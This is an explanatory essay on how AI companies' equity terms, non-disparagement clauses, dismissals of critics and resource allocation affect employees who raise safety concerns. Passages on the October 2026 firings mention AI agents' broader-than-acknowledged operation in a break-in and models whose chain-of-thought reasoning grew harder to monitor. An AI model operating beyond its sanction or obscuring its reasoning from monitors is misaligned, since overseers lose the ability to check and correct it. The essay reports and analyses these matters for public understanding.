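All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The company had already promised that vested equity was safe, so they were presumably worried about something else, such as losing their jobs and unvested shares. That risk accounts for $0.4 million of the $0.6 million in the example.

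In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements had required employees to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The complaint therefore covered private reports to the government, which federal law protects, as well as public criticism. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The commission keeps its investigations confidential, and the complaint alone doesn't show that it agreed with the allegations.

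OpenAI has since also changed its vesting cliff, the time new employees must stay before any of their shares vest. It cut the cliff from a year to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares vested. The company presumably meant technical risks, but a new employee who objects to something in the third month also has less to lose than before.

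### Anthropic's severance clauses

Soon after the OpenAI story, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they had to keep secret. He cited private information and said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, largely confirmed this in July 2024. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He added that Anthropic had decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

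Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked at Anthropic, asked whether the company would still enforce the old clauses on other subjects. He later reported that it had released him from his own clause completely but had not changed its position on everyone else. Complaints about safety at an AI company are often also complaints about management, so a former employee who wanted to write that a particular executive had ignored a warning would have to guess which kind of complaint the company would take it for.

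Anthropic's clauses were milder than OpenAI's. People who refused to sign gave up only money the company was offering them, while those at OpenAI risked losing pay they had already earned. The engineer in the example could turn down six months' severance and still keep $2 million. But secrecy at both companies kept the public from knowing how many former employees were bound not to criticize them.

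In October 2024 Anthropic added the new policy to its safety framework. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and said any such clause would allow the person to disclose that it existed. This is a firmer commitment than a forum comment, but Anthropic can rewrite the framework, as it did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge on training. An employee who wants more certainty can ask for the same promise in their contract.

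### Google DeepMind's non-competes

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them in full. Former employees said six months was common for people who worked on the Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people there contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

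Even with pay, a year under a noncompete is a long time to be away from a field in which a model can become obsolete within months. The restriction is hardest on researchers who object to how their employer builds AI and want to build it differently elsewhere. It may not affect someone who wants to leave for a university or a safety charity, provided the contract does not count that organization as a competitor.

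English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all of them since the nineteenth century. If California did enforce them, Anthropic might have had a much slower start, because its founders came straight from OpenAI. The English rule did not keep everyone at DeepMind. SignalFire found that far more engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. Its figures don't measure how many more would have moved without non-competes, or how many kept a complaint to themselves because they had no job they could move to immediately.

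Google has less power over its employees' vested shares than a private company does, because Alphabet has been publicly traded since 2004. A DeepMind researcher who falls out with the company can sell vested shares through an ordinary broker. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic went public in November 2026, so OpenAI's employees still depended largely on share sales arranged by the company.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

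The listing gave Anthropic's employees a market for their shares. About 5,300 employees together reportedly held $232 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Early employees must hold far more of that than recent ones.

Existing shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they could sell only on certain dates. On the first day, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). This was about 315 million shares, worth nearly $28 billion at the price two days later.

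MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable. Four further releases between 15 December and 2 February cover about 1.3 billion shares, including those of other classes of holder. Another 1.7 billion are released shortly after the company reports its 2026 results, and the remainder in stages over the following year. If the engineer in the example worked at Anthropic, she could have sold perhaps $200,000 of her vested $2 million on the first day and would have had to wait to sell the rest.

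The first release included former employees on the same terms as current ones. That improves on a tender offer in which the company can let former employees sell less than current ones. Anthropic can still dismiss a critic, but once the lock-up ends it can't stop that person from selling vested shares.

The listing makes much less difference to shares that have not vested. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that employees there must stay six months before any of their stock vests. If so, and if the earlier tenure estimates are about right, roughly two in five of Anthropic's staff had no vested shares to sell. These employees also know the company's unwritten rules least well and have the fewest allies. The engineer's expected cost of speaking is still $0.4 million after the listing, although she may find that easier to bear once she has $2 million in the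 bank.

Employees may also choose not to sell. In a tender offer earlier in 2026 that valued the company at $350 billion, investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion of shares, but staff were unwilling to sell that many, according to the human-resources site SightsIn Plus. Those who kept their shares gained substantially, since the later offering price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Employees who keep their shares because they expect them to rise still have a financial reason to want the company to do well, even when they are free to sell.

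Employees who give the money away still have some reason to want the company to succeed. One Anthropic employee has argued that their own shares hardly affect their incentives, because colleagues have pledged far larger sums to the causes they care about, so a committed donor with no shares would have nearly as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The employee offered this as a defence against the charge of personal greed, and it is a good one, but it also implies that selling or donating shares won't make such a person neutral about the company.

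A public share price may create a new pressure against speaking out. If an employee's criticism lowered the price by 1%, their colleagues would together lose $2.3 billion, or about $440,000 each on average, and could watch it happen. They could resent the critic without any prompting from management. There is little sign so far that criticism moves the price this much. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the day Axios interviewed him, and investors still paid a trillion-dollar price two months later. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days afterwards, but MarketWatch attributed this fall of about a fifth largely to the number of shares coming onto the market.

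Insider-trading law bars employees from trading on important information that the public lacks, so a researcher who has just seen an alarming test result might be unable to sell shares until the company discloses it. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic had considered making rank-and-file staff sell through preset trading plans, in which they fix the terms of their sales in advance. Such plans could help employees who criticize the company, provided that scheduled sales went ahead whatever the employee learned or said in the meantime.

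Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that newly rich staff will leave. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million after that company went public. Money on this scale could make worried Anthropic employees bolder inside the company, or it could let them quit and leave behind a staff with fewer doubts. If shares had been keeping unhappy people in their jobs, resignations should rise after the large share releases in early 2027, and some of those who leave should criticize the company more than they did as employees.

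Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An employee who cared only about money would have stayed until November, so his case suggests that financial terms alone don't decide who speaks. Giving up the shares also made his warning more credible, since nobody could say he was talking up his own Anthropic stock.

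He did still own equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept at least part of one fortune when he gave up another. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. An employee with the same fears who had a family to support, a visa that depended on the job and no earlier shares would have found it much harder to leave when he did.

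## Are internal critics punished?

The engineer who was thinking of criticising a product launch guessed that she had a one-in-five chance of losing her job. Whether that was too pessimistic depends on what happened to earlier critics. Several critics at Google and OpenAI have lost their jobs, but both companies deny punishing people for raising concerns.

### What a retaliation claim has to show

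An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that they raised a concern, that whoever decided to punish them knew about it, and that some harm followed, such as dismissal or a lost promotion. A well-known critic can usually show this easily. Most of the argument is about whether the employer's stated reason is weak and whether the employer treated others differently for the same conduct. American courts ask much the same questions.

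A company's stated reason for firing a critic looks weak if it keeps changing, if nobody wrote it down at the time, or if the company had tolerated the same conduct for years. But a true reason can still be a pretext. Suppose 120 employees break a rule against sharing documents, and 20 of them are outspoken critics. The company fires 10 of the critics and 10 of the other 100. Everyone it fired had broken the rule, but the critics were five times as likely to be fired as the other rule-breakers. Nobody could discover this from a single dismissal. They would have to know about the 90 non-critics who broke the rule and kept their jobs, and those people have every reason to keep quiet.

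Observers can just as easily see retaliation where there is none. If a company dismisses 1% of its staff for misconduct each year and 400 employees have signed a critical letter, about four of the signatories will be dismissed within a year by coincidence, and reporters will probably hear about all of them.

### Base rates from other industries

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had brought about 17% of the cases to light. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress, or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

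The 82% figure can't be taken as a worried AI researcher's chance of being punished, because it rests on fewer than 40 cases and on the employees' own accounts. The frauds were also large enough to do the companies serious damage, whereas someone who tells a manager about a flawed safety test seldom threatens the firm's survival.

Surveys of ordinary workers give lower figures, but these vary widely from year to year. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, asks employees who reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. In the United States, 21% said yes in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise probably comes from changes in the survey. In a 2010 survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced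 threats or reprisals.

Successful claims are much rarer. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined complaints under a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In the law's first three years, only 3.6% of the employees won at the initial stage. Many lost on technical points, such as missing a deadline, so this figure underestimates how often retaliation happened.

These figures are a reason to take an allegation of retaliation seriously, but they range too widely to settle any particular case. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI companies, because outsiders don't know how many employees raise concerns.

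### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the web. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that the company's diversity work made no difference and that colleagues should stop writing documents for it.

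Google then accepted what it called Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. A manager told her that parts of the email were inconsistent with what the company expects of its managers. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it for internal review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks.

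Colleagues provided unusually good evidence of how Google treated other researchers. Gebru's team said that nearly half of all papers reached the reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. So Google probably handled this paper differently. That is weaker evidence about Gebru's exit, because an employee who offers to leave if conditions aren't met risks having the employer accept.

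Google also gave the email, a piece of internal criticism, as one of its reasons. To that extent its motive was open, and the dispute was about whether a manager may tell colleagues to stop doing such work. A week later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some employees question their place at Google, but he did not say the decision was wrong.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account, and in February it fired her. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she was using a program to search her messages for examples of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

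If both accounts are right, Mitchell took the files to support her complaint, so her breach and her criticism were parts of the same act. According to an internal document that the news site Motherboard obtained in 2021, Google dismissed 36 other employees over security in 2020, and most of the allegations that year involved mishandled confidential information. This makes Google's explanation more plausible, but ruling out retaliation would also require knowing how many people had moved as many files and received only a warning.

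### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

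Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, particularly China's, from stealing its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to the board, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. Later the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and his conduct when the board fired Altman. He had not signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. The alleged leak was a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he thought was confidential. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about preparing for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

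He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was fired instead of warned. That would be close to an admission of retaliation, and more direct than anything in the other cases, but he is the only source for it. OpenAI told the New York Times in July that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and that it had dealt with the security incident and informed the board before he joined the company.

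Izmailov's dismissal is a rough comparison. OpenAI fired him at the same time over the same kind of allegation, and nobody has reported that he sent the board a memo. If his offence was similar, OpenAI may simply have been firing people it thought had leaked. But he too had spent time on the safety team, according to The Decoder, so a sceptic could say OpenAI was removing people from the side that lost the fight over Altman.

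### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, partly because she doubted that the company could keep it from teenagers. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary of the report by KFGO, an American radio station. The company also told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

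The policy executive's criticism was known inside OpenAI, which dismissed her while it was still preparing the product. The timing alone is weak evidence that she was punished for her criticism, because senior policy executives nearly always object to something. The stated reason is also unrelated to her objection, so outsiders can't test one against the other. OpenAI has a good reason to say little, because it has a duty to protect the privacy of a colleague who complains of discrimination. It would help to know what the investigation found, and whether other executives who faced such a complaint kept their jobs.

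### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper by researchers across the industry on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Changes in how companies design and train models can make that reasoning less informative or remove it.

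Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI let two outside organisations examine its records for six days. They were METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company may have limited this audit and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

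Korbak had also worked on why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that had raised security concerns. OpenAI therefore had a possible motive to resent researchers who worked closely with outsiders, and an ordinary reason to look for a leak.

The researchers answered the accusations on 8 October in separate posts and in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the posts. The table shows what each of them says.

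| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared secrets and removed sensitive details from documents. Senior people knew about his work with other companies. |
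| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |

All three deny that they were The Information's source. They write that the article undermined their work to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also mention rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never put that accusation to them.

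OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken its trust. After they published their letter, it said the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It praised the three for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) without linking it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

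OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo from an unnamed research leader and said staff had received it the day before the researchers went public. The writer "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers had asked OpenAI to let outside assessors work inside the company as promised, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

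#### How strong is the case for retaliation?

The three researchers clearly suffered harm, and OpenAI knew about their work. It is less clear which concern would have led OpenAI to fire them, because they don't describe a specific warning that managers rejected shortly beforehand. Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and the main example is their close work with outsiders. OpenAI seems to regard some of their contact with outsiders as the offence. So the conversations the researchers consider safety work may be the same ones the company considers a breach.

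OpenAI's stated reasons show some signs of weakness. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. If he heard only about METR, and the company later told reporters about a wider pattern without mentioning METR, its explanation changed. OpenAI could answer that Korbak heard only part of the reason. A written notice would have settled this, so the lack of one counts somewhat against the company.

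Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive would have left records. If those records match her account, and the email was OpenAI's only grounds for dismissing her, the dismissal looks very harsh. However, OpenAI claims there were repeated violations, which implies the email was not the only one.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. This is the most damaging detail for the researchers. A leaker would want their messages to disappear, but so would many security-minded people with nothing to hide. The setting also deletes evidence that could clear the researchers. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, notes that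 at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That sounds more like a trade secret than a safety warning, though a model's architecture can also determine whether anyone can monitor it.

The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). After such a scare, a company might suddenly enforce its rules on everybody. This would explain why conduct the researchers considered normal in September got them fired in October, even if nobody wanted to silence them. It wouldn't make the dismissals fair, because staff need to know that a rule has changed before they can follow it.

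All three worked on safety, but they had also written together, shared contacts and worked on related problems, so a single leak investigation could easily have reached all of them. Their dismissals are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. If so, other employees probably spoke to METR and Redwood under the same uncertain rules. The best available evidence would be whether any of them shared as much as the three did and kept their jobs, but OpenAI has not said. It also has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information they shared, who received it or whether anyone warned them first.

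#### What lawmakers and regulators have done

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their party was in the minority, so they could not compel a reply.

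Casar and his colleagues also cited a New York Times report that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Because these two employees took their warning to executives, what happened to them afterwards would be a clearer test of retaliation than the October dismissals.

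California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan describes both as covering more than the firings, but investigators who can demand documents might come across the real reasons for the dismissals.

The researchers may have little legal protection even if their account is accurate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects employees who report a concern to the government or within their company, but not those who take it to private outsiders or the press. He thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected, and he reserved judgement on the firings until more facts were known. On his reading of the law, firing someone for talking to Redwood could be legal even if it was retaliation in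 the everyday sense.

### Why breach and pretext look alike

Confidentiality makes these disputes hard to settle even when everyone is honest. An employer can't describe a leaked secret without revealing more of it, and lawyers will advise against publicly accusing a named person. The employee can't quote the disputed messages to show they were harmless, because that might breach the confidentiality agreement and confirm the employer's accusation.

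The effect on an outsider's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of pretext after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the reason is a pretext ÷ how likely it is if the breach was real).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a critic was dismissed on a pretext. The company then announces that the person mishandled sensitive information, but gives no details. It would say this in perhaps 95% of cases of pretext and 90% of real breaches, so the chance rises only to 31%. A denial from the employee is nearly as uninformative, since most guilty people and nearly all innocent ones would issue one.

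Evidence about how OpenAI treated other employees is more useful. Learning that ten colleagues had shared similar information and received only a warning would raise the probability of pretext from 30% to 68%, if that finding were five times as likely under pretext as otherwise. OpenAI could release such a comparison without revealing the secrets, and the comparison would support its account if that account is right.

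The exercise also explains why people disagree so sharply about the same dismissals. When the public evidence barely changes anyone's mind, people keep the opinion of the company they already had. Those who remember OpenAI's old exit agreements will start out thinking punishment more likely than those who have worked in corporate security do.

### Critics who kept their jobs

As far as outsiders can tell, most people who criticise AI companies from inside do not lose their jobs over it. The fired researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development. This was only a mild test of OpenAI's tolerance, because the company had supported the idea. Leo Gao and Micah Carroll tested it more by adding much blunter comments, and there is no public sign that either was punished. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger kept a senior job while publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon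 about the pace of development.

In June 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier company to sign by name the letter asking for a right to warn the public. He remained at the company, though he had said he had no particular criticism of it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the letter, writing that staff had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information.

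Achiam's rule fits much of the record. People who expressed opinions, even alarming ones, generally stayed. But Google accused Mitchell of moving information out of the company, and OpenAI said or hinted that Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni had shared company information. This supports the companies' claim that they punish breaches rather than dissent. Gebru and Beiermeister are exceptions, since their companies didn't accuse them of leaking.

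A sceptic would say that the red line suits the company. General warnings about AI do a company little harm and may even make its products sound powerful. Details of a failed test or an unmonitored model could bring in regulators, and those details are nearly always confidential. A company could therefore apply Achiam's rule evenly and still suppress the criticism that matters most. The rule also has a sound purpose, because the same details could help a rival or a thief. Achiam worried that colleagues would stop trusting safety researchers who might disclose what they learned.

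Google's record suggests that the manner of protest matters too. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders. A month later nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed their letter against military contracts, and Time's report mentions no dismissals.

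Critics can be harmed even if they keep their jobs. Platformer described a pattern in which a technology company sets up a team to worry about its products, loses interest, and responds to complaints by dissolving the team and declaring its work everyone's responsibility. Even if every member gets a new post and reporters have no dismissals to count, the members have lost the position from which they could object.

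### How a justified dismissal can silence others

A chilling effect is silence among people who were not punished but saw, or believe they saw, others punished. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals from OpenAI had this effect within a week, because their former coworkers could no longer tell what was allowed. The claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

Suppose the engineer with $2 million in unvested shares talks to an outside evaluator every week as part of her job. Before the dismissals she put the chance of losing her job over this at 1%. Afterwards she thinks it equally likely that the three did something serious, which she would never do, or that they did much what she does. In the first case her risk is still 1%. In the second she puts it at 20%. Her overall estimate is

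0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%,

and her expected loss rises from $20,000 to $210,000. She may well start declining the evaluator's calls. If OpenAI had convinced her that the breach was serious, her estimate would have stayed near 1%. In this example the secrecy about the reasons does nearly all the damage, and it does so even if the dismissals were entirely justified.

A vague rule can also deter more than a strict one. If OpenAI required approval for every message to an outside group, the engineer could get it and carry on, though she would find the process tedious. When she doesn't know what the rule is, the safe choice is to stop talking to outsiders. The memo's assurance that nobody loses their job for raising concerns doesn't help her much, because she worries that sharing a test result with METR might not count as raising a concern.

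Employees are better informed than the public, which could make the effect weaker or stronger. Some of Korbak's colleagues may have known exactly what he shared and thought that OpenAI was right. Others heard only what Wang called "vague rumors", and frightened people can imagine the details. The company also wanted some caution. If the three really did leak designs, the rule is working as intended when employees discuss designs less on Signal. The harm comes if people also stop reporting problems to their managers.

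Nobody outside OpenAI can yet measure whether the firings have made staff reluctant to talk. Staff still talked to reporters in November, but anonymously, as they might have done without the firings. The company did bring in outside assessors that month, so the firings did not end that work as the three had feared. The assessors are well placed to notice any such reluctance.

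## How can a company profess safety and work to other priorities?

A company's leaders can be sincere about safety while most of its money, talent and computing power go to other work. Sociologists have studied such gaps between stated and actual priorities since the 1970s, and few of their explanations depend on anyone lying.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure, such as departments, job titles and written policies, because laws, professions and public opinion define it as proper. Having it makes an organisation look responsible and helps it survive, even if it does nothing for the work. The standard view, that this structure exists to coordinate work, did not fit researchers' repeated observations of people breaking rules, leaving decisions unimplemented and carrying out inspections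 too vague to control anything. Safety was one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. Once it becomes a public issue with its own experts and programmes, organisations take on both.

Following safety policies to the letter can slow the work down, so organisations let their practice differ from their policies, which is called decoupling. Managers avoid checking the work too closely and rely on what Meyer and Rowan called a "logic of confidence and good faith". At an AI company, the chief executive might trust the safety team to catch dangerous models, the safety team might trust engineers to run its tests properly, and the engineers might assume that somebody senior reads the results. Even if all of them were honest, it could be that nobody knew whether the system worked.

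Governments, customers and recruits now expect a frontier AI company to have a safety framework, a safety team and published risk assessments. California requires large developers to publish a framework, so even a company that did not care about safety would have one.

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that decoupling between means and ends, where staff follow a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. This decoupling grows where people can't easily tell whether an activity produces the result they want. They expected it to complicate internal structures, cause perpetual reform, and divert resources from the organisation's core goals. It is likely in AI safety because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model is safe. A company with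 this problem might look very conscientious because it writes long reports and revises its rules often.

Decoupling can also happen without anyone choosing it. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, decoupling was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. Some unintended decoupling is very likely at a company that doubles in size every eight months.

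### Rewards and small exceptions

In his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr observed that universities hope professors will teach well but promote them for research. He also compared American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. Their commanders presumably wanted victory just as much in both wars. But soldiers in the Second World War went home when it was won, so they had a personal reason to win it, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, so they had a reason to stay out of trouble until then.

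The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later formalized this logic. If a job has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. An AI company can easily measure whether a product shipped on time and how many people use it, but not whether a careful engineer prevented a disaster. If it wants people to spend time on safety, it may therefore need to weaken the reward for shipping, which few fast-growing companies would want to do.

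The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had shown unexpected damage on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the safety margin sufficient, and flew again. More damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers argued for a delay because they were worried about the cold. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had largely followed their own rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

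A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle programme lost Challenger on its 25th flight. If the chance of disaster had been 2% on every flight, the programme would have had a 62% chance of getting through the first 24 without one. An AI company that shortens its tests before several releases and sees no harm has similarly weak evidence that the shorter tests are enough, and each new model may be riskier than the last.

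### Signs an outsider could look for

These theories suggest paying less attention to a company's policies and more to how it allocates scarce resources and makes awkward decisions. At a frontier AI company, the obvious scarce resource is computing power. A safety team with its own allocation is better placed than one that must ask for each experiment, because the person who grants the request also has a product to finish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use computing power and have an auditor check the figures. Its sample disclosure gives 64% to research on making models more capable and 4% to other research, but these figures are illustrative, and outsiders don't have the real ones.

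Many companies have a committee with the formal power to stop a release, but it is hard to verify that the power is real. It is more credible if the committee has used it when the delay was expensive. An unused veto is hard to interpret, since the company may never have needed it or nobody may have dared to use it.

Kerr's argument applies most directly to reporting lines and promotions. A safety researcher who reports to the head of a product may have to argue against the person who decides their pay. It would help to know how many people each company has promoted after they found a fault that delayed a launch. The remaining sign is publication, which outsiders can partly observe. Letting staff publish embarrassing findings about the company's own models is a stronger sign than publishing findings only about rivals' models, because it can damage the company's reputation.

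None of these signs is conclusive. Some safety work needs very little computing power, and a company may have good reasons to keep a result secret.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over those four years. The commitment was unusually measurable for an AI company, but its wording left unclear whether the team would receive a fifth of the total at once or a little each year, and whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

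The words "to date" also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of computing power fell by nine-tenths.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never got close to 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. The article appeared days after Leike resigned. He wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes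 have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to the company's work on releasing models safely and said it needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power the team had received. OpenAI had that figure, and publishing it would have been the simplest way to show that Fortune's sources were wrong.

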